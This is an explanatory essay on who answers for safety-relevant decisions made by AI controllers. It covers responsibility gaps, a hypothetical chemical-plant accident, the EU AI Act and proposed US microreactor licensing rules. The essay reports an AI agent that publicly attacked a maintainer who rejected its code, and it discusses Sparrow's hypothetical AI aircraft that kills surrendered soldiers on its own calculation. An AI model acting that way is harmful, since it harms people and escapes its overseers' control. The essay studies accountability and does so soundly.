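# Who is accountable when an AI controller makes a safety-relevant decision

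## What does it mean to be accountable for a machine's decision?

Accountability is the duty of a person or organisation to answer for a decision and to bear consequences if the answer is inadequate. Most rules that impose this duty were developed for human decision-makers such as ship captains, doctors, drivers and plant managers. Companies now hand some decisions to AI controllers, software that uses a component learned from data to choose actions for a physical or operational process, with or without a person's approval. When an AI controller contributes to an accident, regulators, courts and investigators still need a person or company to answer for it, because software cannot compensate a victim or lose a licence.

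A court may want to know who must pay, an investigator may want to know which part failed and how, and a regulator may want to know whose job it was to prevent the failure. People use the word "responsible" for all three.

### The senses of responsibility

In 1968, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsible" with a short story about a sea captain, which Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reprints. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship, although he blamed the winter storms. Some people thought he was insane, but doctors considered him responsible for his actions. Courts held him criminally responsible for his negligence and civilly responsible for the lost lives and property.

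Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a position, such as a ship captain's duty to the passengers. Causal responsibility means contributing to an outcome, which even something without a mind, such as a storm, can do. Liability responsibility is a legal obligation to compensate for harm or accept a penalty. Capacity responsibility is the ability to understand and control one's own conduct.

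A person can cause harm, or be liable for it, without being to blame. In Johnson's example, a driver who has a heart attack and runs a stop sign causes the crash but may deserve no blame for it. Under strict liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product even after doing everything possible to make it safe. Johnson says blame typically requires three things together: the person had the capacity, did something wrong or neglected a duty, and thereby caused the harm. A bank's night guard who forgets to check a door, and lets in a burglar as a result, meets all three conditions.

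An AI controller can be a cause, and it can also have a task. In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues propose diagrams that show who is responsible for what. In these diagrams, an automated driving system has the role of driving while it is switched on. However, they mark such entries with an asterisk and hold that an AI system has no agency and cannot be morally answerable for anything.

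A person is answerable for something if others can appropriately ask them to justify it. Ryan and colleagues prefer answerability to blame because safety engineers try to maintain a "just culture", in which staff report mistakes without fear, and because every system carries some residual risk, so developers who took every reasonable precaution may still have an accident. Those developers owe an explanation, and whether they also deserve blame depends on the reasons they give.

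In *Responsibility without consciousness*, Lacey (2015) finds at the core of Hart's 1968 book the older idea that people are answerable only if they can understand the considerations that bear on an action and direct their own behaviour. A language model can now produce a fluent justification on request, which makes the line between people and software look less sharp than it did in 1968. But accountability also includes bearing the consequences if the justification is poor, and nobody can make the model do that.

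Responsibility also covers both future duties and past failures. Before a hazardous system starts work, its makers and operators usually write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a defined use. The safety case helps to establish who has which duty. After an accident, as Ryan and colleagues point out, lawyers can use it to find out where the risk got through and who failed to meet their duties.

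### What a controller does

A controller repeatedly measures something, compares the measurement with a target, and adjusts a valve, motor or heater to close the gap. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on machines that act in the world, defines its subject by this kind of continuous feedback. An old refinery and a new robot use much the same loop but differ in the rule that turns measurements into actions.

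Most industrial loops use a fixed rule, commonly a formula with three terms:

u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫e dt + Kd · de/dt

Here e is the gap between target and measurement, and u is the adjustment. The terms depend on the current gap, its accumulated past and its rate of change, and an engineer sets the three K values. Anyone who has those values and the measurements can work out what the controller will do. With a good model of the plant, an engineer can often prove that the temperature will settle.

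A learned policy replaces the formula with a neural network containing thousands or millions of numbers, which a training program adjusts until the network performs well on past operating data or in a simulator. Once training stops, the network usually gives the same output for the same inputs, as the formula does. But nobody can tell from the numbers how it will behave. Engineers have to run it in a given state to find out what it will do there, and a plant has far too many states to test them all. Its behaviour is hardest to predict in conditions that were missing from the training data, and accidents often start in unusual conditions.

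A language-model agent is even harder to predict. It receives instructions and readings as text, writes its next step, and may call other software to carry that step out. The program that runs it often picks each word with some randomness, so identical readings can lead to different actions. Rewording an instruction can matter as much as a change in a temperature reading. The range of possible actions is also wider, because it depends on which tools the agent can use, not on how far a single valve can move. Ryan and colleagues leave general-purpose models such as ChatGPT out of their analysis because they assume that, for now, nobody uses one as the main decision-maker in a safety-critical system.

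EU legislators made similar distinctions in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* lists codes for the bodies that certify AI products, with separate entries for rule-based and search-based systems, several kinds of machine learning, generative AI, and emerging types "including Agentic AI". A body must seek approval for the types it intends to assess.

### Normal control and the safety function

Engineers in hazardous industries assume that controllers will sometimes be wrong. Two international standards build on that assumption. IEC 61508 covers the functional safety of electrical and programmable equipment, and IEC 61511 is its counterpart for chemical plants, refineries and similar sites. Both call for separating normal control, which keeps a process running well, from the safety function, which brings the process to a safe state. In a chemical plant the safety function is often a trip.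 It has its own sensor, logic and valve, and when pressure crosses a set limit it shuts the process down regardless of what the normal controller is doing. Trips are usually simple fixed rules. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at all but the lowest of its four integrity levels.

Those levels are a measure of reliability. For a trip that acts no more than about once a year, level 2 means that it fails on somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of the occasions when the plant needs it. The rate of dangerous events is then a simple product:

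dangerous events per year = demands on the trip per year × probability that the trip fails

If a trip fails 1 time in 200 and normal control pushes the process to the limit once in ten years, the trip will miss a dangerous event about once in 2,000 years. A learned controller that pushes the process to the limit every year raises that to once in 200 years, even though the trip is unchanged. The separation therefore limits the damage that a single bad decision can do, but a bad controller can still make the plant ten times more dangerous.

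An automatic shutdown, or trip, protects only against hazards that somebody foresaw. If it shares a pressure sensor with the normal controller, one false reading can make both fail. Shutting a process down is also dangerous in itself, because the heat and pressure have to go somewhere.

### In, on and out of the loop

Accountability also depends on how much control people have over the system's actions. A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot act until that person approves. A person is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can overrule or stop it. People are *out of the loop* if nobody can intervene before the action takes effect.

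Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on timing as much as on job titles. An operator with a stop button is on the loop if a fault takes ten minutes to become dangerous, but in practice out of it if the fault takes two seconds. One plant can have all three arrangements. Its controller may need approval to start a batch but not to adjust the cooling, which an operator only monitors. Engineers deliberately keep people out of the loop for the safety trip so that it doesn't have to wait for approval.

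### A hypothetical accident

Suppose a chemical plant runs a reaction that gives off heat, and pumps cold water through a jacket around the vessel. A learned controller, rewarded in training for saving energy, sets the water flow. One night a batch runs hotter than any in the training data, and the controller lowers the cooling flow. Temperature and pressure climb for eight minutes before an independent trip system cuts the feed and shuts the plant down. But the material already in the vessel keeps reacting, and the pressure overshoots. A spring-loaded relief valve opens and vents hot vapour through a pipe that ends near a walkway, burning a worker.

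The trip and the relief valve both worked, and no person ordered the cooling cut. Six parties contributed to the outcome.

| Party | Part in the story | A question for them |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trained the controller and sold it | Did the training data include hot batches with low cooling? |
| Integrator | Connected the controller to the cooling valve and set the lowest flow it could choose | Why allow so low a flow? |
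| Plant company | Bought the system and runs the site | Why does the vent pipe end near a walkway? |
| Plant manager | Approved the change from the old controller | On what evidence? |
| Control-room operator | Was on the loop, with a switch to manual control | What did the screen show during the eight minutes? |
| Regulator | Accepted the plant's safety case before the change | Did anyone report the new controller, and did anyone check it? |

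Hart's senses of responsibility settle part of the question. The controller, the hot batch and the position of the pipe are all causes. The plant company's role gives it a duty to protect its workers, whoever wrote the software. Liability depends on local law, which may make the company pay without finding anyone at fault. Blame is harder to assign because each of the six could give a partly good answer. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands": when many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard even in principle to establish who is responsible, and some people are unfairly blamed or excused. Johnson traces the problem to the division of labour in modern engineering, where people work on pieces of a project that they cannot fully understand. Project managers commonly address it with a chart that assigns each task to a name, but Ryan and colleagues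 consider such charts too coarse for the supply chain behind a machine-learning system. Some philosophers go further and argue that a learning system can leave a responsibility gap, in which no human can fairly be held responsible for the harm.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, assigns duties in advance to some of these parties. It entered into force in August 2024 and regulates systems by risk. It bans a few practices, sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, requires transparency from some others and leaves the rest alone. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product covered by one of the product-safety laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if the product also needs a third-party assessment. Or its use may be listed in Annex III. The main duties fall on the provider, which develops an AI system or puts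 it on the market, and lighter ones on the deployer, which uses it. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the first bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and most other rules since 2 August 2026. The 2026 regulation postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, in large part because the technical standards were late. The first of those standards, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, according to the latest update of the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

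The cooling controller may not count as high-risk. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the infrastructure entry in Annex III covers digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and a chemical plant is none of these. The controller could still qualify through the product route, since pressure equipment falls under one of the Annex I laws. But its purpose is to save energy, and under the European Union's amended text, software that serves only non-safety optimisation is not a safety component unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

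The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contain a close parallel. Software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance may be a safety component if the design is such that a malfunction could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. Legislators amended the definition two months after the draft was published, but they kept the test based on failure. The model provider in the plant case could reply that the independent trip stops a malfunction from endangering anyone, though that is hard to maintain when a worker was burned. It could also argue that software added to an existing plant is not a component of the pressure vessel as a product.

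If a unit of the same type and model is lawfully on the market before August 2028, the high-risk duties will apply to the controller only after a significant change in its design. Companies routinely retrain learned controllers, so whether the duties apply may depend on whether retraining counts as such a change.

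## Can a learning system leave nobody responsible?

In the chemical-plant accident, each of the six parties had a partly good excuse. The idea that a learning machine can leave a responsibility gap goes back to 2004, when Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to make things turn out differently.
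2. A machine that learns behaves in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully predict or control.
3. So neither of them is responsible for what it does.
4. Nobody else knew more or had more control, and the machine cannot answer for itself.
5. So nobody is responsible.

The fourth step is mostly implicit in the original. The first step comes from everyday practice. A person who burns down a house with an ordinary candle has to answer for the fire, but if the candle explodes, people blame the manufacturer. On this account, an operating manual gives the operator control of a machine by listing what the machine will do, but a learning machine can do things that no manual lists.

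The second step rests on a history of programming. Someone who writes a program line by line can find and fix every error in it, but the designer of a neural network cannot. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, the designer has to allow mistakes because the system learns from them. Matthias gives the example of lifts that learn to shorten waiting times in an office tower. If they strand an executive for half an hour and a deal falls through, the manufacturer may be able to prove that average waits will approach the optimum, but could not have predicted this delay. Human supervision often doesn't help either, because some systems, such as the control computer of a nuclear power plant, are too fast and complicated. Since giving up such machines is unrealistic, Matthias wants a way to deal with the gap in morality and law.

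The plant accident casts doubt on the second step. If the controller had stopped learning before it was installed, engineers could have tested it on simulated hot batches. The integrator also set the lowest flow the controller could choose, so people controlled its range of actions even though they did not control each one. An engineer could have foreseen that the controller might cool a hot batch too little, because its developers trained it to save energy and never included a hot batch in its training, even though nobody could have predicted that it would cut the flow on that particular night.

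Much of the dispute is about what kind of foresight responsibility requires. Matthias requires foresight of the particular event, and rejects statistics about how often lifts perform well as an answer to the question of responsibility. Ordinary judgments of blame require less foresight. For example, someone who stores petrol beside a stove is to blame for the fire even if they didn't know which spark would start it.

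### Killer robots

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons. Sparrow imagines an AI-guided aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It does so because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, not because of a targeting error. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be tried.

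The programmers may have warned the army about the system's limits, and an autonomous system can make choices they did not predict, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. A commander is responsible for artillery shells that land off target, but if the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander would be held responsible for a decision that someone or something else made. Punishing the machine would require making it suffer, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but do not understand them well enough to bear the blame.

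Sparrow also holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He concludes that using these weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame, so armies should not deploy them. Matthias, by contrast, expects learning machines to remain in use.

The argument applies only to machines with something like aims of their own, and Sparrow accepted in 2007 that existing weapons were still comparable to long-range artillery. The plant's controller, which turns sensor readings into a valve setting, is also like artillery in this respect, so on Sparrow's terms the people who chose to use it can be held responsible for what it does, as a gunner can for a stray shell. It is less clear whether the comparison fits a language-model agent that writes its own plans.

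### Answering for the decision to use it

Somebody decided to install the controller, even if nobody could control each of its actions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a properly trained commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system can be to blame when it kills civilians. The same goes for a car company manager who releases a vehicle knowing that its behaviour is not predictable enough. They are less sure about developers, who have less power over the decision. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that either the harm is blameless, or designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for it. To them the main question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

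Under this reply, the first person to consider in the plant case is the manager who approved the change. The manager may have done nothing wrong if they had seen good test results on hot batches. But if they approved the change to cut the energy bill and never asked about unusual batches, they cannot plead ignorance, because they were at fault for not asking.

Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings, but treats that as a separate point. He has some reason to do so. A manager at a sister plant could have signed the same form just as carelessly and never seen a hot batch. Both managers took the same risk, and only one has an injured worker to answer to. But the same is true of two drunk drivers when one hurts someone and the other gets home safely, and nobody thinks drunk driving creates a responsibility gap.

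Champagne raises a harder objection in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), arguing that if a robot is truly autonomous, its makers do not cause its actions, and even a morally perfect company could not influence them. The objection applies only to autonomy that resembles free will, which a cooling controller does not have. Champagne also agrees that society can demand answers from the people who release such robots, as long as it does so before the release.

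### Taking responsibility by role

People can also be responsible because of the position they hold, as Hart's sea captain was. Champagne and Tonkens argue that a person can accept the blame for a robot in advance, and Kiener argues that a person can accept it afterwards. Before anyone switches the controller on, the plant company could name one manager to answer for it.

This is fair only if the role comes with real power. A manager who can reject the controller, raise its minimum flow or shut it off has that power. The control-room operator had a switch and eight minutes to act, and may have been looking at a screen that showed nothing wrong. Blaming the operator could create a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled.

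### Is there a special gap at all?

Other philosophers doubt that learning machines raise a new problem. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new technology. Peter Königs accepts that gaps may arise but thinks they should not worry anyone much. In Champagne's account of the argument, a gap can open only when nobody was careless or malicious. If a manufacturer or operator was careless, they are to blame in the usual way, so people still have a reason to be careful.

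Champagne replies that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is. That is mostly a point about words. When lightning kills a hiker, nobody is responsible, and few people see this as a flaw in their moral practices. Champagne's stronger point is that people build robots and could choose not to.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps and considers it an advantage of autonomous machines that they make these gaps possible. That may have some appeal where every option is terrible, but nobody at the plant faced a tragic choice, since the aim was only to lower the energy bill.

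Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI with bridges. Society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if it lowers the total risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it means for AI. They also object to letting engineers set the threshold, because engineers' idea of reasonable care may differ from what the public would accept. British and other courts have faced a similar problem with doctors, and have moved away from relying only on expert opinion in negligence cases.

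The objection is a good one and helps explain the gap. If there were an agreed list of tests for a learned cooling controller, it would be fairly easy to judge whether the provider and the plant manager had been careless. Without one, each can say they did what seemed reasonable.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate wrongly treats responsibility as a single thing. They distinguish four responsibility gaps, which can occur separately.

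A culpability gap, the kind Matthias and Sparrow had in mind, opens when harm occurs and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. A moral accountability gap opens when people cannot explain their own decisions to those affected, as when a doctor relies on a diagnosis from a system that nobody can interpret. A public accountability gap is the same failure in public bodies, which have to explain themselves to citizens. It grows when an agency buys its software from a private company that keeps the workings secret. An active responsibility gap exists before any harm, when the people who build or use a system do not see preventing harm as their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it.

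All four could be present at the plant. Each party has an excuse for the burn. The manager may be unable to tell the injured worker why the cooling fell. The regulator may have to explain to the public why it accepted a safety case without knowing about the new controller. The integrator may have assumed that the provider had tested hot batches, while the provider assumed that the plant would test them.

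Machine learning accounts for only part of this, since the problem of many hands is much older. Explaining the model would not be enough either, because an explanation an expert can produce months later does not help the operator during the eight minutes.

Their remedy is "meaningful human control", which sets two conditions. *Tracking* requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the human reasons that matter. The plant fails this test because its controller responded to energy costs and nothing made it respond to the safety of someone on the walkway. *Tracing* requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can and cannot do and accept that they may have to answer for it. The plant passes this test only if someone there knew that the controller had never encountered a hot batch.

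### Mapping who was responsible for what

A group at the University of York has developed a way to find such holes before an accident. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *What's my role?*, start from a simple formula:

Actor (A) is responsible for Occurrence (O)

The actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system. The occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. "Responsible" can mean morally responsible, or it can have any of Hart's role, causal or legal senses. The group divides moral responsibility into attributability, which means that the actor did something voluntarily, and accountability, which means that others rightly praise or blame the actor for it.

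The analysts draw actors and occurrences as boxes and join them with labelled arrows, which may show that one actor is subordinate to another or acts in its place. The diagram also includes resources that one actor produces and another uses, such as a dataset or a warning on a screen. The analysts can then trace a weakness in the training data to the person who has to cope with it years later.

They then check each box against a set of guidewords, asking whether a task could be insufficient, misassigned, overloaded, duplicated, missing, late or incorrect. Safety engineers have long used guidewords, for instance to ask what happens if a process receives too much of a chemical. After an accident, the analysts add the guideword that applies and relabel the arrows, so that a task someone held becomes a cause, a ground for blame or a liability.

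The group applied this method to the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. In the diagram, the automated driving system has only a causal link, for its late warning, and the company has a moral link, for its poor safety culture. The safety driver bears both moral blame and the only criminal liability.

The plant accident might look like this:

| Actor | Occurrence | Guideword | Link after the accident |
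|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Supply training data that covers the plant's batches | Insufficient | Causal; moral if it knew that hot batches occur |
| Integrator | Set the lowest cooling flow | Incorrect | Causal, possibly legal |
| Nobody | Test the controller on hot batches | Missing | None yet |
| Plant manager | Approve the change on good evidence | Insufficient | Causal and moral |
| Control-room operator | Notice the falling flow and take over | Late or overloaded | Causal; moral only if the screen showed the problem |
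| Controller | Choose the cooling flow | Incorrect | Causal only |
| Plant company | Route the relief vent away from people | Incorrect | Causal, probably legal |
| Regulator | Check the change to the safety case | Missing or insufficient | Causal |

The third row is the most useful. Before the accident, somebody can fill an empty place in the actor column in an afternoon by assigning the job. Afterwards, the empty place is a responsibility gap, though a fairly ordinary one. The natural question is then who had the authority to assign the test and didn't, which leads back to the plant company and its manager.

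The method does not measure blame. Ryan and colleagues admit that judgments about moral accountability may be highly subjective, and point out that there is little agreement on good practice for safe machine learning. The diagram is also limited by the information available. In the Tempe case, they had to treat Uber's engineers as one institution because the public documents did not name the individuals.

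### When no one can answer

A better map of who is responsible will not help if nobody can be held accountable. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that some arrangements of people, software and institutions make accountability impossible unless the arrangement itself changes. They reason that accountability is a status, like being a company director, that an institution must confer, and only on someone who can justify a decision and face the consequences. If no such candidate is available, the institution cannot make anyone accountable.

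Researchers used 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to identify 20 conditions that undermine accountability. They found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source system for running AI agents. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used graphics library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on them. The agent had a human-looking identity on several sites, and for more than a week nobody could find out who was running it.

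Any software meets some of the 17 conditions, since it is never a natural person and cannot learn from punishment, so the count is less striking than it looks. The more useful result is a scale of how hard the problems are to solve. At one end are problems that existing measures can solve, such as an organisation that has not decided who is in charge. Most conditions lie in the middle and would take new rules or different commercial incentives to fix. Accountability is conceptually impossible only at the far end, where every candidate lacks the necessary capacities. There, Nguyen and colleagues write, governance can only "relocate or contain" the problem, for instance by holding a human liable regardless of fault or by restricting the use of such systems.

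The chemical plant is far from that end because it has a street address, a manager and a regulator. An agent with no traceable owner may be close to it, and such agents have revived interest in an old proposal.

### Should the AI itself be liable?

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the European Commission consider, as a long-term option, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" who would have to compensate for any damage they caused. The AI Act instead places its duties on providers and deployers.

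The main objection to holding the AI itself accountable is that it cannot do what accountability requires. Nguyen and colleagues argue that it cannot feel remorse or experience punishment, and that better engineering will not change this. Paying damages does not require remorse, since companies pay them without feeling any. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry more that if the robot pays, its makers and users may think less about whether they were at fault and how to prevent the next accident.

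Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, defend a narrower version. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can separate, so that an AI could face sanctions without having a vote. They draw on the legal treatment of ships. A ship's owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law allows a court to arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to cover its own server costs and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harmed someone, a court could seize its funds or "arrest" its software.

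Leibo and colleagues think that requiring every AI to have a human sponsor will often fail, because the sponsor may die, hide, or argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. They suggest that agents hold registered capital or insurance, an idea they take from the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave owner could set aside for a slave to trade with.

The Roman precedent also shows the danger, because the fund capped the owner's liability at whatever was in it. A company could do the same today by giving a risky controller a small account and its own legal identity. The burned worker would then have a claim against an almost empty account, and not against the plant company's land and equipment. Personhood makes most sense where no owner can be found, and even there it depends on reaching the agent's money or servers. That is harder than seizing a ship in port, because software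 can run as copies in several countries at once.

### What a statute can close

Legislators can close the compensation gap most completely, by making the plant company or the provider pay regardless of fault. Some statutes now also stop a defendant from arguing that the AI acted on its own. Legislators can fill the empty row in the York table by requiring a named party to test the controller on unusual batches before it goes live. They can also improve public accountability by making agencies disclose which systems they use and stopping their suppliers from keeping everything secret.

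The law can only partly secure active responsibility. It can give an engineer an obligation, but not the skill or willingness to meet it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that liability rules rarely apply to risky conduct that has not yet caused provable harm, and that a rich company may just pay the fine. A law can also require the plant manager to give the injured worker an explanation, but if nobody can work out why the model cut the cooling, all legislators can do is prohibit such models from controlling the valve.

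The culpability gap is the only one a statute cannot close directly, because legislators cannot make a blameless person blameworthy. They can shrink it in advance by imposing clear duties to test, since anyone who ignores such a duty can no longer plead ignorance. But if everyone at the plant had met every duty and the vapour had still burned the worker, the law could decide who pays compensation, but nobody would be to blame.

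## Who must be in charge of a nuclear reactor that can run itself?

Legislators can shrink a responsibility gap by giving somebody a clear duty before anything goes wrong. US nuclear law does this by licensing individuals as well as companies. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, anyone who manipulates a reactor's controls must hold a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates civilian reactors. Controls are the equipment that directly changes the reactor's power or its reactivity, which is the tendency of the chain reaction to speed up or die away. The company that runs the plant needs its own operating licence.

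Under section 50.54 of the NRC's regulations, a company may let only licensed operators and supervised trainees work a reactor's controls. It must also keep a set number of licensed operators on shift, with one at the controls whenever the reactor is running. Under Part 55, a candidate applies to the NRC by name, has a medical examination, and takes a written examination and an operating test. Once licensed, operators take an operating test every year and a written examination every two years. A senior operator, who holds a higher grade of licence, directs the others. The NRC can modify or revoke any of these licences, so an operator can lose the right to work the controls even if the company keeps its reactor.

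The NRC examines each person who will operate the controls, because at an existing plant that person may have to act correctly to limit an accident. Few rules for automated systems single out a person so directly. The EU AI Act, for instance, puts its main duties on providers and deployers, which are usually companies.

### Plants that need nobody to act

Engineers are now designing reactors that should stay safe even if everyone walks away. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to adapt its rules in March 2026 by issuing Part 53, which *NRC Unveils First New Reactor Licensing Process in Decades to Speed Deployment* (2026) describes as the first new reactor licensing framework in decades. Part 53 introduced a new kind of licence holder, the generally licensed reactor operator, for plants where nobody has to act to limit an accident.

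On 1 May 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a further set of rules, Part 57, in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). Microreactors would produce from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts, and companies hope to mass-produce them for remote towns, military bases and industrial sites. In its cost analysis, the agency assumes 2,235 applicants over 40 years. When the draft came out, no commercial microreactor was operating anywhere, according to Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules for new era*.

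The details below come from the proposed Part 57, and the final rule may differ. A presidential order of May 2025 set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rule. The NRC has finalised a different rule under the same order. It lets companies reuse safety data from military and Energy Department reactor projects, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

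To use Part 57, a company would have to show that nobody outside the controlled site would receive more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts), roughly the dose from one abdominal CT scan, in any of a broad range of accidents. Each reactor could hold at most 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium. The reaction would have to slow down by itself if the power rose. Nuclear fuel also keeps giving off heat after the reaction stops, much as the batch in the chemical plant kept reacting after the trip, so the design would have to carry that heat away without relying on pumps or people.

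The NRC would then sort these plants into two classes. A plant is *operator-dependent* if people must act to keep the dose within 1 rem, and *operator-independent* if the design shows that nobody has to. The agency would decide each plant's class when it approves the operating licence, and any plant not shown to be operator-independent would count as operator-dependent.

### A licence without an application

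An operator-dependent plant would need individually licensed operators, much as existing plants do. At an operator-independent plant, the proposed regulation itself would license the staff through a general licence, "hereby issued" to anyone whose job may involve manipulating the controls, as long as that person observes its conditions.

| | Operator-dependent plant | Operator-independent plant |
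|---|---|---|
| How a person gets the licence | Applies to the NRC by name | Takes a job that may involve the controls and completes the company's training and examinations |
| Training programme | NRC approves it in advance | NRC inspects it but does not approve it |
| Examinations | NRC approves each one and decides who gets a licence | NRC approves the programme; the company sets and marks the examinations |
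| Medical examination | Every two years | None |
| How the NRC learns of staff changes | Company reports a departure or reassignment within 30 days | Company sends a list of names once a year |
| How the licence ends | Expires, or NRC revokes it | Lapses when the person leaves the job; NRC can suspend it |

The NRC would routinely learn who these operators are only from the yearly list. The list supports inspections, according to *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57*, a briefing by Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy (2026) to the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety. A new operator could work for most of a year before the regulator saw their name. The company would know the name, though, and would have to keep every operator's examination answers and training records for as long as they worked there.

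So the employer would take over from the regulator the job of checking the individual, and the regulator would check the employer. This is sensible if the plant is safe without people, but it depends on good inspections. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Proposed Part 57*, a summary on the agency's website, inspectors would make targeted visits to these plants rather than being stationed there full time. The agency is also losing staff. NRC Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the people who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks", as FedScoop reported. The White House's budget plan for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs.

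### What the operator could still do

Even at a plant that needs no operator, the company would have to give an operator the means to receive data on the reactor, send out maintenance staff promptly, carry out the operator's part of the emergency plan, and immediately start a shutdown "from their location".

The company would also have to show operators the true state of the safety equipment, including whether relief valves are open or closed. The NRC adapted this from requirements it imposed after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A control room light there went out when the system signaled a relief valve to close, and the licensed operators in charge thought the valve was shut when it was stuck open and draining coolant.

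In an emergency, the company could depart from a condition of the plant's licence if the action was immediately needed to protect the public and no permitted action that would protect people equally well was immediately apparent. A generally licensed operator or a senior operator would have to approve the departure first. A control program could recommend a departure but could not approve it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission admits that this fits awkwardly with the rest of the scheme, because it does not expect these operators to perform any safety function or to be able to affect radiation doses much. But it says that it "cannot predict every possible scenario", and the emergency power exists for events that nobody predicted.

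Elsewhere the proposal removes the need for a person. *Load following* means that a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals, for example from an electricity grid, a hydrogen factory or a district heating network. Section 50.54 does not allow it at existing plants. Part 57 would allow it if at least one of three safeguards can immediately refuse a demand that might endanger the plant:

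- an automatic protection system with stricter limits than the ones the plant's safety case relies on
- an automated control system
- a licensed operator

The plant needs only one of the three, so a control system could take the operator's place. Under the proposal, a licensed person would also not have to monitor the plant during load following while other equipment that can affect its power is in use. The proposal does not distinguish between control systems that follow fixed rules and those that have learned from data. The NRC would still review the system as part of the design.

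### Remote and autonomous operation

An operator who can shut the reactor down from elsewhere need not be at the plant. The proposal provides for some sites to be empty, since it requires a physical inventory of certain kinds of fuel at least every six months at plants "that do not have personnel on site". It also drops the fixed staffing numbers in section 50.54. Each company would instead propose its own staffing plan, backed by studies of what people would have to do, and the approved plan would become part of the licence. The general licence covers the "facility or facilities" where an operator works, so one person could apparently be in charge of several reactors.

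An operator in another city relies on a communications link. If the link fails during an accident, the operator cannot monitor the plant or shut it down, and safety depends entirely on the reactor's design. The NRC's classification is meant to guarantee that the design is enough. But the operator is there partly for events that the designers did not foresee, and some of those, such as a storm or a cyberattack, could also cut the link.

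The NRC says much less about autonomous operation. Its website summary lists autonomous operation among the features that Part 57 would permit, and Dickson and colleagues include it among the subjects a company's safety report must cover. Yet the part of the proposal on operators defines load following but not autonomous operation. Near the end of the notice, the NRC calls remote and autonomous operation a "paradigm shift" and asks the public whether it should allow them, and what extra requirements it would need if it did.

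Even the proposal's sympathisers see this question as unsettled. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* argues that applying rules written for large reactors to very small ones may add cost without a matching gain in safety. But it lists the assumptions about remote and autonomous operation among the points that will decide whether the proposed rule works or creates "a new set of boundary problems".

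The draft plan sets no minimum number of operators, but it would still require someone to be in charge of a reactor that runs autonomously. A licensed person would have to be able to start a shutdown and approve an emergency departure, and would have to directly supervise any change to the fuel in the core unless the reactor is a type that refuels while running.

### What the named person is for

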